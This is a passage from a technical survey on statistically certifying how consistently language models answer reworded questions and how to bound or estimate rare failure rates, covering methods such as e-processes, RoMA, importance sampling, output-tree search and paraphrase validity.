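Two other systems use e-processes to certify a different property, namely which answer a model gives most often to a single prompt. Users often ask a model the same question many times and take the majority answer, a practice called self-consistency. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, provide a rule for when to stop asking. Their procedure tests the leading answer against the runner-up and against all other answers combined. With a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the expected number of responses is roughly

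$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most common answers. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about 60 responses if the answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and about 540 if they have 50% and 40%.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) handles questions whose possible answers cannot be listed in advance. The tester names a target answer, such as "Liverpool", before sampling. To test it against a rival, such as "Napoli", the tester multiplies wealth by $1 + \lambda$ after each "Liverpool" and by $1 - \lambda$ after each "Napoli", where $\lambda$ is the fraction of wealth staked, and ignores other answers. If "Napoli" is at least as likely as "Liverpool", the expected gain is zero or negative.

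An answer that has not appeared yet could still be the most common one. CITE therefore also requires a lower bound on the target's probability to exceed an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer. At a permitted error of 5%, this upper bound is about 6.6% after 100 responses. Ota and colleagues show that the expected number of responses does not depend on how many answers are possible.

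Both methods certify the most common answer to one fixed wording. If they certified "Liverpool" for the original football question, the model could still usually answer "Napoli" when made-up words were added. To certify the most common answer over variants, the tester would need to draw a fresh variant for each response. The answers would then be independent draws from the distribution across variants, and the same formulas would apply. The tester would also need a judge to group equivalent answers, so that "Liverpool" and "Liverpool FC" count as one.

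Taking many responses from a few variants would not work. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, examined the same issue across different mathematics problems. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, many times each. For each problem, they used some of the responses to pick a leading answer, then tested on the rest whether that answer had a share above one half. The leading answer's share averaged only about 42% over all problems, yet the test passed on 24% of them.

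These passes are not necessarily errors, since the model may well favour one answer on those problems. They are errors if the tester applies them to the average problem, for which the permitted rate of false passes was 5%. When Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe instead treated each problem as one draw, the test correctly issued no certificate. They also calculated that repeated responses to a single AIME problem, however many, give no more information about the average than about two responses to different problems. The limit is probably higher for variants of one question, which differ less than separate problems do, but there is a limit whenever wording affects the answer.

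If responses are the only cost, the best design is one response per variant. If each new variant has its own cost $c_v$, for example because a person has to check it, and each response costs $c_r$, the best number of responses per variant is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_v}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same variant. At the AIME value of $\rho = 0.48$, a variant that costs four times as much as a response justifies two responses.

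Even then, the most common answer might have a share of only 40% across variants, and so an inconsistency rate of 60% relative to that answer. To certify a rate below 5%, the tester would have to show that the answer's share exceeds 95%, which requires the earlier bets against a rate of 5%.

### Bayesian stopping

Many Bayesian statisticians do not consider optional stopping a problem. After $k$ disagreements in $n$ variants, the data change the prior distribution of the disagreement rate $p$ only through the factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, which is the same whether the tester planned $n$ in advance or stopped because the results looked good. The updated distribution is therefore the same, and no correction is needed.

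*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses this approach in optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. The program stops testing when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when further data barely narrow it. Under the updated distribution, this interval has a 97% probability of containing the true value. In nine tests of about 2,000 planned trials each, optstop would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full-run scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

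These tests used an interval width of 5 percentage points, which may not settle whether a rate near 2% is above or below 5%. The program is more careful with very rare events: if the estimated rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. The nine tests did not trigger this safeguard because their lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

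Bayesian and frequentist guarantees differ. Suppose a tester starts with a uniform prior and stops as soon as the probability of a rate below 5% reaches 95%. If the models that arrive for testing have rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, at most 5% of those that pass will have a rate of 5% or more. But a model with a rate of exactly 5% will pass more than 12% of the time within 208 variants, just as it did with the recalculated Clopper-Pearson bound. Developers have good reason to submit borderline models for certification, so the assumption of evenly spread rates is hard to defend, and a certificate with 95% confidence needs the frequentist guarantee.

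A tester can still use a prior to decide how to bet. If the tester spreads the starting wealth over the disagreement rates below 5% according to a prior, the result is a valid e-process for any prior, and a poor prior only makes the test longer. With an even spread from 0 to 5%, the model passes after 88 variants without a disagreement, while the Bayesian stopping rule needs 58.

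## Failure rates too small to observe directly

Aviation guidance limits the most serious failures to about one in a billion per hour of operation, and Levy and Katz (2021) ask in *RoMA* how a neural network could meet such a target. Plain sampling can't establish it. By the zero-failure formula, a bound of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 4.6 billion draws without a failure, which would take 146 years at one query per second. If one draw fails, the requirement rises to about 6.6 billion. Hoeffding's inequality requires $\ln(100)/(2 \times 10^{-18})$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, draws, which would take 73 years at a billion queries per second. The target is also per hour, so a system that answers one query per second would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10 trillion per query.

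Measuring a small failure rate takes more draws than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a tester needs about 10 million draws to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate. That many draws would contain about 100 failures.

A tester who wants to make fewer queries has to use more information than the count of failures. Some methods assume that scores follow a particular curve, and others use the model's token probabilities.

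### Reading the rate from a fitted curve

A classifier gives every possible label a confidence score, and these scores are informative even if the top label never changes. If random changes to an input leave the second-placed label at about 10%, a switch is unlikely. If they sometimes push it to 48%, a switch may be close. RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, works as follows:

1. It makes random changes to one input, up to a set size.
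2. For each altered input, it records the highest confidence given to any label other than the original one. This is normally the runner-up.
3. It applies the Anderson-Darling test to check whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution.
4. If they do not, it replaces each score $x$ with $(x^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, a Box-Cox transformation, with $\lambda$ chosen to bring the scores close to normal. It then repeats the test and returns no result if the scores fail again.
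5. It calculates how many standard deviations the failure threshold lies above the average score, and reads the probability of exceeding the threshold from the normal curve.

In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 altered copies of an image and counted a wrong label with a confidence above 0.6 as a failure. The scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure rate of about 4%. For another image, the threshold was 3.7 standard deviations above the average after the transformation, which gives a rate of about 1 in 10,000. A threshold six standard deviations above the average would give a rate of about one in a billion.

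Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. Levy and Katz argue that RoMA's results are sound because the Anderson-Darling test prevents it from ever treating non-normal scores as normal. However, finding no departure from normality does not prove normality. Confidence scores can't exceed 1, so they are never exactly normal, and the approximation is likely to be worst far from the average.

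RoMA also treats the estimated average and standard deviation as exact. Even if the scores were normally distributed and the true failure rate were one in a billion, sampling error alone would spread most estimates from 1,000 altered inputs between about 0.2 and 5 in a billion. RoMA's output is therefore an estimate, and a certificate would need an upper bound that allows for this error.

### How far the checks on RoMA reach

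In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into ever smaller regions until it can label each one safe or unsafe. Exact Count gives the true failure rate but is practical only for very small networks. It finished on six synthetic ones, with these failure rates in per cent:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
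| Exact Count | 10.6 | 20.9 | 50.3 | 55.4 | 68.2 | 95.4 |
| RoMA | 9.6 | 20.8 | 50.5 | 54.4 | 67.9 | 95.4 |

The largest gap is one percentage point. On six other networks, including five from an aircraft collision-avoidance system with about 300 neurons each, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, but there were no exact answers to compare its results with.

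*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes RoMA as a tool for regulators, concludes from this comparison that statistical verification can give safety-critical industries the accuracy they demand. The table does not support that conclusion. An error of one percentage point is ten million times the aviation target, and the lowest failure rate in the table is above 10%. At such rates, counting failures in 10,000 random draws would usually come within a point of the true rate too, so the comparison only shows that RoMA works at failure rates high enough to measure without it.

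Levy and colleagues also applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model they used to label sentences as positive or negative. They made up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 sentences by replacing words with others that had similar numerical representations. The scores were normally distributed for 81.6% of the sentences with one version and 75.1% with the other. The estimated share of variants that kept the correct label averaged 97.2% for the first version and 96.6% for the second. Some of the changed labels may have been right, since words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar representations.

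They then simulated typing errors by replacing single characters. This time the scores were not normal, even after transformation. The estimates from 500 sentences, with 500 variants each, were nevertheless close to the results of trying every possible replacement in all 1,821 sentences:

| Share of variants that kept the correct label | Estimate | Exhaustive count |
|---|---|---|
| First version of BERT | 94.44% | 94.61% |
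| Second version | 93.94% | 93.84% |

Levy and colleagues take this as a sign that RoMA's results can be informative even without normality, though they acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies. But the failure rates here are 5% to 6%, so a sample of 250,000 variants contains thousands of failures. When the data extend past the failure threshold, a fitted curve can have the wrong shape and still have about the right area beyond that threshold.

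A far tail is different because the sample contains no scores from it. The highest of 1,000 normal scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so an estimate at six standard deviations depends entirely on the assumed curve. Suppose that one variant in 1,000 contains a phrase that always changes the answer. A sample of 1,000 would miss every such variant 37% of the time. The other scores could then pass the normality test and produce an estimated failure rate of one in a billion, which would be a million times too low. Without the assumption of normality, 1,000 draws with no failures support an upper bound of 0.46% on the failure rate at 99% confidence.

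BERT is also a poor guide to current language models. The version in the experiments chooses between two labels instead of writing text, and it has 110 million parameters, less than 1/600 as many as a 70-billion-parameter Llama. RoMA doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need its confidence scores. For the football question, it would need the model's confidence in Napoli for every variant, which a system that returns only text does not supply.

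### Forecasting from the highest scores

A curve fitted to all the data mostly reflects typical cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compared this approach with one that uses only the most extreme cases. They estimated the probability $p$ that a Claude model would give a particular harmful response to each prompt, then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

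They converted each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at high scores the share of prompts above $\psi$ often follows

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores. The score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds is the one where $S(\psi) = 1/n$, so the forecast is $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$.

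This method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a normal curve fitted to all the scores. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The two methods differed much more on a second task, forecasting the share of prompts whose probability would exceed a cut-off such as 50% when too few such prompts appeared in the test. Forecasts from the ten highest scores were typically off by a factor of six or seven. Those from the normal curve were off by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 test prompts and 11,000 with 1,000, so more data made them worse. These experiments did not test RoMA, but they show that a normal curve can be badly wrong in the tail.

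A tester could use the same method on prompt variants, with $p$ as the probability that a variant leads to Napoli. They would need token probabilities or many responses per variant, and the result would be a forecast with no confidence level. The forecast would also depend heavily on which ten scores are highest, and it would assume that later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the original sample, while going from 1,000 variants to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

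### Sampling where failures are common

If failures concentrate on certain inputs, a tester can use importance sampling, which draws those inputs more often and corrects for the oversampling as CELEUS does. Kim and colleagues applied it to arithmetic word problems made from templates with varying names and numbers. They counted a failure when the majority answer over several responses was wrong. For one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

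The program starts with uniform draws, gives more weight to the values that appear in failures, and repeats this ten times. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the new one, each failure on an input $z$ counts as $P(z)/Q(z)$. The program takes 10% to 50% of the final draws from $P$, which stops any failure from counting as more than 10.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer queries than uniform sampling for an interval of the same width, but the median reduction was a factor of 4.6 over the 17 combinations of model and template, with the largest number of votes and 10% of draws from $P$. The intervals also rely on a normal approximation, so they do not have the Clopper-Pearson guarantee. In some combinations, a million draws produced no failures. Importance sampling needs observed failures to work from, so Kim and colleagues could report only the ordinary upper bound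 of about 5 in a million for these combinations.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method for a single fixed prompt. The method alters the model's internal activations, rather than the inputs, to make harmful responses more likely, then reweights the results to reflect the original model's probabilities. With 500 responses, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

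Another approach needs no access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random strings of 40 tokens make a model write 20,000 tokens or more. The method starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. The shortest of those responses sets a cut-off. Small random changes to the 100 prompts then yield 900 new ones whose responses are at least as long as the cut-off, and the process repeats. Each round narrows the sample to prompts about a tenth as common as those in the round before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 queries. Plain sampling with the same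 number would have found about one such response.

The rounds work because response length rises gradually. A consistency test would need a graded score, because a judge that returns only "agree" or "disagree" would not show which consistent variants were closest to failing. The results also depend strongly on the prompt distribution, which Eshra and colleagues derived from the vocabulary of a second model. Replacing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They checked four of their set-ups against plain sampling and found close agreement, but they do not claim accuracy for much rarer events.

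### Searching the tree of possible outputs

For a fixed prompt, a model's possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Once a search finds a harmful response, this product gives its exact probability, however unlikely random sampling is to produce it.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove lower bounds on the probability of harmful output. Its judge can label an unfinished response harmful, and every continuation then counts as harmful too. The program adds up the probabilities of the separate harmful branches it finds. The rest of the tree can only increase this total, so the total is a lower bound that holds with certainty, not just at some confidence level.

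The program guides its search with a direction associated with harm, which is the difference between the model's average internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses. It repeatedly extends the partial response that has the best combined score for probability and similarity to this direction. If the direction is poor, the bound is weaker but remains valid.

The experiments used two small open models, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, and a budget of about 1,000 tokens. Sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses in the reported runs, so the Clopper-Pearson lower bound was always zero. The search gave proven lower bounds from about $4 \times 10^{-34}$ to about $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, except in two settings where it found nothing. The smallest bounds have no practical meaning, since at a rate of $4 \times 10^{-34}$ a service producing a billion responses a day would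 average one such failure in more than $10^{24}$ days. But at $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, a million responses to that prompt should contain at least one harmful response on average. Several experiments used a judge that only checked for listed keywords, so some of the responses it counted as harmful may have been harmless.

A lower bound can show that failures exist but cannot certify that there are none. A result of zero means only that the search found nothing, and even a positive result can be far below the true failure rate. In the run with the highest lower bound, the upper bound from sampling was still 10%. The method also needs the model's weights, because it uses activations and token probabilities, so an outside tester could not use it on a model available only through an online interface.

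An upper bound requires the program to track what it has not explored. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) do this in *BEAVER*, the verifier that Lumos can call. If the search has found acceptable responses with total probability $s$ and violations with total probability $v$, the true violation rate must lie between $v$ and $1 - s$. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished response, and it needs token probabilities but not activations. They tested it on responses of at most 32 tokens and called a prompt risky if its violation rate exceeded 10%. In a test for toxic text from Qwen3 4B, BEAVER classified 54 of 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and left 104 undecided.

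In that test, the search left about 22% of the probability unexplored on average. To prove a violation rate below one in a billion, it would have to account for all but a billionth. At the 10% threshold, plain sampling is also competitive. The 2,500 model steps allowed per prompt would be enough to generate about 78 full responses, and if none were violations, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the violation rate would be 3.8% at 95% confidence. BEAVER's answers are certain, but sampling could easily settle many of the prompts it leaves open, with a small chance of error.

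For a consistency certificate, a tester could treat any answer other than Liverpool as a violation and search over the model's random token choices for a single variant. Searching over variants as well would rarely give a useful lower bound on the failure rate. If the tester draws 100 made-up words from a list of 1,000, there are $10^{300}$ equally likely variants. Finding a million that always lead to Napoli would prove only that the failure rate is at least $10^{-294}$.

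## When a language model writes the variants

A program that picks 100 made-up words from a fixed list defines its variant distribution exactly, as does a Lumos program with stated weights. No such program covers all the ways of rewording a question, so testers usually ask a language model for paraphrases. The variant distribution is then the model's output distribution for a given instruction and temperature. Nobody can write this distribution down, but the Clopper-Pearson bound requires only independent draws from a fixed source. If the generator stays the same during the test and each paraphrase comes from a separate call, the bound is valid for the paraphrases this generator would write.

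Suppose GPT-4.1-mini rewords the football question in 59 separate calls and the target model answers Liverpool every time. The tester can state, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of GPT-4.1-mini's rewordings change the answer. The rate could be much higher for a different generator, or for GPT-4.1-mini with a new instruction, such as to sound casual.

### Specification or stand-in

A tester can treat the generator as part of the specification, much as a car crash test uses a fixed speed and barrier even though few real crashes match them. If a buyer and a developer agree on a generator, they can use the certificate to decide whether the model meets the requirement, without assuming anything about users.

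Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, use a generator in roughly this way to compare embedding models, which turn texts into numerical summaries. A language model writes new paraphrases during each of six runs, so developers cannot train on a fixed list. Frank and Afli chose Gemma 3 27B as the generator because it changed more of the wording than gpt-oss-20b and took about a fifth of the time, although gpt-oss-20b preserved meaning slightly better (4.44 against 4.26 on a scale from 0 to 5). These are sensible reasons for a benchmark, but they don't address whether the paraphrases resemble what people write.

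On the other reading, the generator stands in for users. Most people who see a certificate will probably assume this, since companies that deploy models care about how their customers word questions. Faghih and colleagues argue that strictly filtered paraphrases vary less than real prompts, so the inconsistency they measure is a lower bound on what users experience. If they are right, a certificate's upper bound on inconsistency based on such paraphrases is too low for users. But their argument is uncertain, because their filter removes near-copies of the original question, which real users often write and which probably change the answer less often.

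### From generated wordings to users' wordings

Let $G(v)$ be the probability that the generator writes the wording $v$, and $U(v)$ the probability that a user who asks this question writes it. Let $f(v)$ be the probability that the target model's answer to $v$ disagrees with the reference answer. The function $f$ is the same in both cases, because the model receives only the text. The two inconsistency rates are

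$$p_G = \sum_v G(v)f(v), \qquad p_U = \sum_v U(v)f(v).$$

The total variation distance $d$ between the distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of wordings. The difference between the rates is $\sum_v (U(v)-G(v))f(v)$. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if $f$ equals 1 wherever users are likelier to write the wording and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals $d$. Therefore

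$$\lvert p_U - p_G \rvert \le d.$$

If the certified rate is 1% and the distance is 0.2, the rate among users could be as high as 21%. The bound is useful for low rates only when the distributions are very close.

A limit on the ratio of the probabilities can be more useful. If no wording is more than $W$ times likelier among users than from the generator, then $U(v) \le W\,G(v)$ for every $v$, and summing gives

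$$p_U \le W p_G.$$

With $W = 5$, a certified rate of 1% becomes 5%, at the same confidence level. But $W is infinite if users write even one wording that the generator never produces, and a generator that writes fluent English will almost never produce "who came 2nd grp C ucl 18/19". The tester can set such wordings aside. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of users' prompts and the ratio stays below $W$ for all others, the rate among users is at most $W p_G + \varepsilon$. With $W = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 3\%$, a certified 1% becomes 8%.

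In practice, testers know neither $d$ nor $W$. They can calculate $G(v)$ if the generator is open, but they have no formula for $U(v)$ and cannot get it from a sample of prompts either. Most wordings in such a sample occur only once, so their frequencies are poor estimates of their probabilities. Two samples from the same group of users might hardly overlap.

Some evidence suggests that the variants language models write differ greatly from those users write. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for paraphrases without specifying a type. Their automatic rules classified most of the results as synonym replacement or a more formal style. Fewer switched between active and passive voice or used features of African American English, and almost none changed only the prepositions. The rules make many errors, so these proportions are rough.

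The mix of types can strongly affect the rate. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested nine models on reworded questions about chest X-rays. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6% to 8% of the answers. Restructuring the sentence changed 10% to 15%, and changing the framing from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" changed 25% to 35%. (The last figure may include some real changes of meaning, since a radiologist can see a sign of a disease without concluding that the patient has it.)

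If the rate is 7% for synonym replacements, 12% for restructured sentences and 30% for changes of framing, a generator that writes these types in proportions of 70%, 20% and 10% has an overall rate of about 10%. Users who write them in proportions of 10%, 20% and 70% have an overall rate of about 24%.

A tester can limit $W$ by drawing equally from each type of wording. Suppose that five types cover every user's wording, and that within each type the generator's wordings fail as often as users' do. Then no type can be more than five times as common among users as in the test, so the failure rate among users is at most five times the certified rate, whatever their mix of types. The assumption of equal failure rates within each type is untested, and typing errors are an obvious case where it could fail.

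In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of paraphrases with that of typing errors and other small changes to words. They recorded the worst drop in accuracy within each group of changes, averaged over six collections of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points with word-level changes and 0.4 with paraphrases written by GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B lost 7.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really cope better with paraphrases, or that rewriting by a language model makes questions easier by standardising their language.

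The comparison exaggerates the difference. The word-level group contains more kinds of change, so its worst result would tend to be larger even if every kind were equally harmful. The default setting also gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error, a far higher rate than most people's. Still, a certificate based only on fluent paraphrases would leave out a kind of variation that affects these models' answers.

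### What a sample of real prompts can establish

If a model gives consistent answers to 59 independent wordings of a question from real users, a tester can certify a 5% bound for users directly, without a generator or a value for $W$. These wordings are hard to collect. Chataigner and colleagues point out that privacy limits access to users' prompts, and a log may contain few versions of any one question. Common requests, such as asking a shop how to return an item, are easier to collect. People can also be paid to write paraphrases, but someone rewording a question on request may write differently from someone who wants the answer.

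A smaller or more general sample can at least show when generated prompts are a poor stand-in for user prompts. Suppose we give a classifier equal numbers of each, and it identifies the source correctly with probability $a$. The best possible classifier has accuracy $(1+d)/2$, so the distance $d$ is at least $2a-1$. An accuracy of 75% on fresh examples would put the bound $p_G + d$ at about 0.5 or more, which is too high to be useful. An accuracy near 50% would not prove that the distributions are close, because a better classifier might still separate them.

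Generated paraphrases can also help a tester use real prompts efficiently. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, developed a method for testing robots, where simulations are easier to run than real trials. The method tests each candidate success rate by betting on the real trials, and uses the simulations only to decide how much to bet. Chen and Weng prove that the resulting confidence sequence is valid whenever the real trials are i.i.d., even with a poor simulator, which only makes the intervals wider.

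A consistency certificate would use generated paraphrases in place of simulations and user prompts in place of real trials. If about 1% of the paraphrases change the answer, the tester can use the earlier bet of 1% against 5%, which passes a model after consistent answers to 73 user prompts. But no bet can certify a 5% bound with fewer than 59 user prompts, however many paraphrases the tester generates.

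### Paraphrases that change the meaning

A generator sometimes writes a paraphrase that asks something else. If a share $\eta$ of the paraphrases are invalid in this sense, the measured rate $p$ mixes two rates:

$$p = (1-\eta)\,q + \eta\,r,$$

where $q$ is the rate among valid paraphrases and $r$ the rate among invalid ones. The tester does not know $r$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Solving for $q$ at these two extremes gives

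$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{p-\eta}{1-\eta}\right) \le q \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p}{1-\eta}\right).$$

With $p = 15\%$ and $\eta = 10\%$, the rate among valid paraphrases lies between 5.6% and 16.7%. The lower figure applies if every invalid paraphrase changed the answer, and the higher one if none did. The higher figure exceeds 15% because unchanged answers to invalid paraphrases lower the measured rate.

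For an upper bound, only the right-hand side matters. With $\eta = 10\%$, a certified bound of 5% becomes 5.6%, and it rises only to 7.5% even if a third of the paraphrases are invalid. Invalid paraphrases can therefore make a good model fail the test, but they do less to make a bad one pass.

Faulty paraphrases cause more trouble for claims that a model is inconsistent. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly but averaged 89.7% over all wordings. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic filter of Faghih and colleagues on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. If the filter had wrongly accepted faulty paraphrases in all of those cases, the error rate on valid wordings could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. That range includes the 6% error rate on the original questions, so these figures alone do not establish that valid rewording makes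 GPT-4.1 less accurate. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%, which would narrow the range considerably.

### How often paraphrases are valid

Published validity rates are hard to compare because researchers define validity differently. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. A judge model applying this standard found only five failures in 2,400 word-level changes, mostly where a change damaged a phrase like "greater than". Yu and colleagues told human annotators to reject any paraphrase that added, removed or changed a key entity, relation or condition.

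An example from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows why the definition matters. The question asks which two terms people use to describe weather. The paraphrase changed the answer option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a description of how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Two annotators rejected the paraphrase because the question asks for terms. A tester who cares only about whether the correct option stays the same could reasonably accept it.

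In the most detailed human check, Chataigner and colleagues had annotators examine 4,452 paraphrases of short passages from a test of social bias. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases with instructions for five types of change. A valid paraphrase had to preserve the meaning, sound natural and make only the requested change. For changes between active and passive voice, only about 33% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. For synonyms, 62% of DeepSeek's were valid, though 98% of the passages received at least one valid version.

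The two thirds of voice changes counted as errors did not necessarily alter the meaning. In 57% of GPT-4o's voice errors and 67% of DeepSeek's, the model failed to follow the instruction, for example by also replacing a word with a synonym. For synonyms, the most common problem was unnatural wording. These error rates are therefore suitable as $\eta$ only if the certificate is meant to be limited to natural paraphrases of a specified type.

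Chataigner and colleagues also built automatic filters and compared them with the human labels. In this table, precision is the share of accepted paraphrases that were valid, and recall is the share of valid paraphrases that the filter accepted. The last column gives Cohen's kappa between two annotators for each generator:

| Type of change | Precision | Recall | Kappa (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
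| Formal style | 93% | 90% | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Prepositions | 89% | 91% | 0.76, 0.92 |
| African American English | 83% | 76% | 0.45, 0.59 |
| Synonyms | 67% | 91% | 0.23, 0.16 |
| Voice | 43% | 72% | 0.51, 0.33 |

More than half of the voice changes that passed the filter were invalid. For synonyms, the annotators agreed barely more often than expected by chance, so the true validity rate is uncertain. None of the annotators had expertise in African American English.

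Even a high share of suspect paraphrases may have little effect on the result. In a second paper, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan asked a fine-tuned version of MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, 861 yes/no questions about X-rays, with about five paraphrases each. For 114 of the questions, at least one paraphrase changed the answer. They then removed 857 of the 4,251 paraphrases that negated the question or changed its meaning, for instance from "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?". The number of questions with a changed answer fell only from 114 to 104.

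This is reassuring about the original result, because a fifth of the paraphrases could in principle have caused all 114 changes. It is less reassuring about the model, which apparently often gave the same answer when it should have given the opposite one. "Can you rule out X?" should normally get the opposite answer to "Is X present?", yet unless the 857 suspect paraphrases were heavily concentrated on a few questions, most of them belonged to the 747 questions whose answer never changed. A consistency test would count those unchanged answers as agreement. Automatic rules also produced the labels that identified the suspect paraphrases, and clinicians had individually reviewed a paraphrase for only 28 of the 861 questions.

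A tester can include the uncertainty about validity in the certificate. Suppose 2 of 200 paraphrases change the answer, and people check a separate random sample of 200 and find 10 invalid. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the two estimates gives upper bounds of 3.57% on the measured rate and 9.0% on the invalid share. The rate among valid paraphrases is then at most $3.57/0.91 \approx 3.9\%$, with 95% confidence. The checkers should not know which paraphrases changed the answer, or they may be tempted to reject those to excuse the model.

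### Filters, duplicates and batches

A certificate based on filtered paraphrases covers only those that pass the filter, so its rate of changed answers can differ from the generator's overall rate. If the filter accepts a share $s$ of the paraphrases, the rate among accepted paraphrases is at most $1/s$ times the overall rate. The overall rate has no such limit relative to the accepted rate, because every rejected paraphrase might have changed the answer.

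Two filters can also remove very different numbers of paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues began with an average of 8.4 paraphrases per GSM8K question. Requiring GPT-5's approval as well left 7.3, while requiring GPT-5.4-mini's left only 4.4. Yet GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell less with GPT-5.4-mini's stricter filter (to 2.7%) than with GPT-5's (to 2.0%). This difference is about seven questions and may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that rejecting more paraphrases makes a filter better.

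Filters can also remove the wordings of particular groups of users. Chataigner and colleagues rejected paraphrases that an older language model scored as much less predictable than the original. This check worked worst for African American English, possibly because the older model is biased against the dialect. A certificate based on such a filter would cover fewer of the wordings that speakers of that dialect use.

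When a paraphrase is rejected, a tester sampling for a certificate should draw again until one passes. Chataigner and colleagues instead kept the original sentence when no paraphrase of a passage passed. That is reasonable for comparing accuracy on a whole collection, but in a certificate it would add copies of the base prompt to the sample and lower the inconsistency rate.

Removing duplicate paraphrases changes the distribution being tested. Suppose a generator writes one common paraphrase half of the time and each of 50 rare ones 1% of the time. If ten of the rare ones change the answer, the rate of changed answers is 10%. Removing duplicates from a very large sample leaves 51 paraphrases, ten of which change the answer, so the rate rises to nearly 20%. If only the common paraphrase changed the answer, removing duplicates would lower the rate from 50% to about 2%. The tester should therefore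 keep duplicates in the count. If the model's answers are fully repeatable, the tester can reuse the earlier result for each duplicate instead of querying the model again.

The most common threat to independence is asking for several paraphrases at once. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five different paraphrases of each question in one reply. They tested 34 models on six collections of multiple-choice questions. On average, a model's answer changed across the original and its five paraphrases for 15% to 30% of the questions.

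Adding wordings can never reduce the number of different answers, and faulty paraphrases would also increase it. The growth that Lunardi and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence that their paraphrases were good, although they took it as a sign of this. More usefully, average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase in each reply, so position in the list seems to make little difference on average. The five paraphrases may still not be independent, since a single misreading of the question can affect all of them.

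If $n$ paraphrases come in batches of $m$ and the outcomes within a batch have correlation $\rho$, the average is about as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

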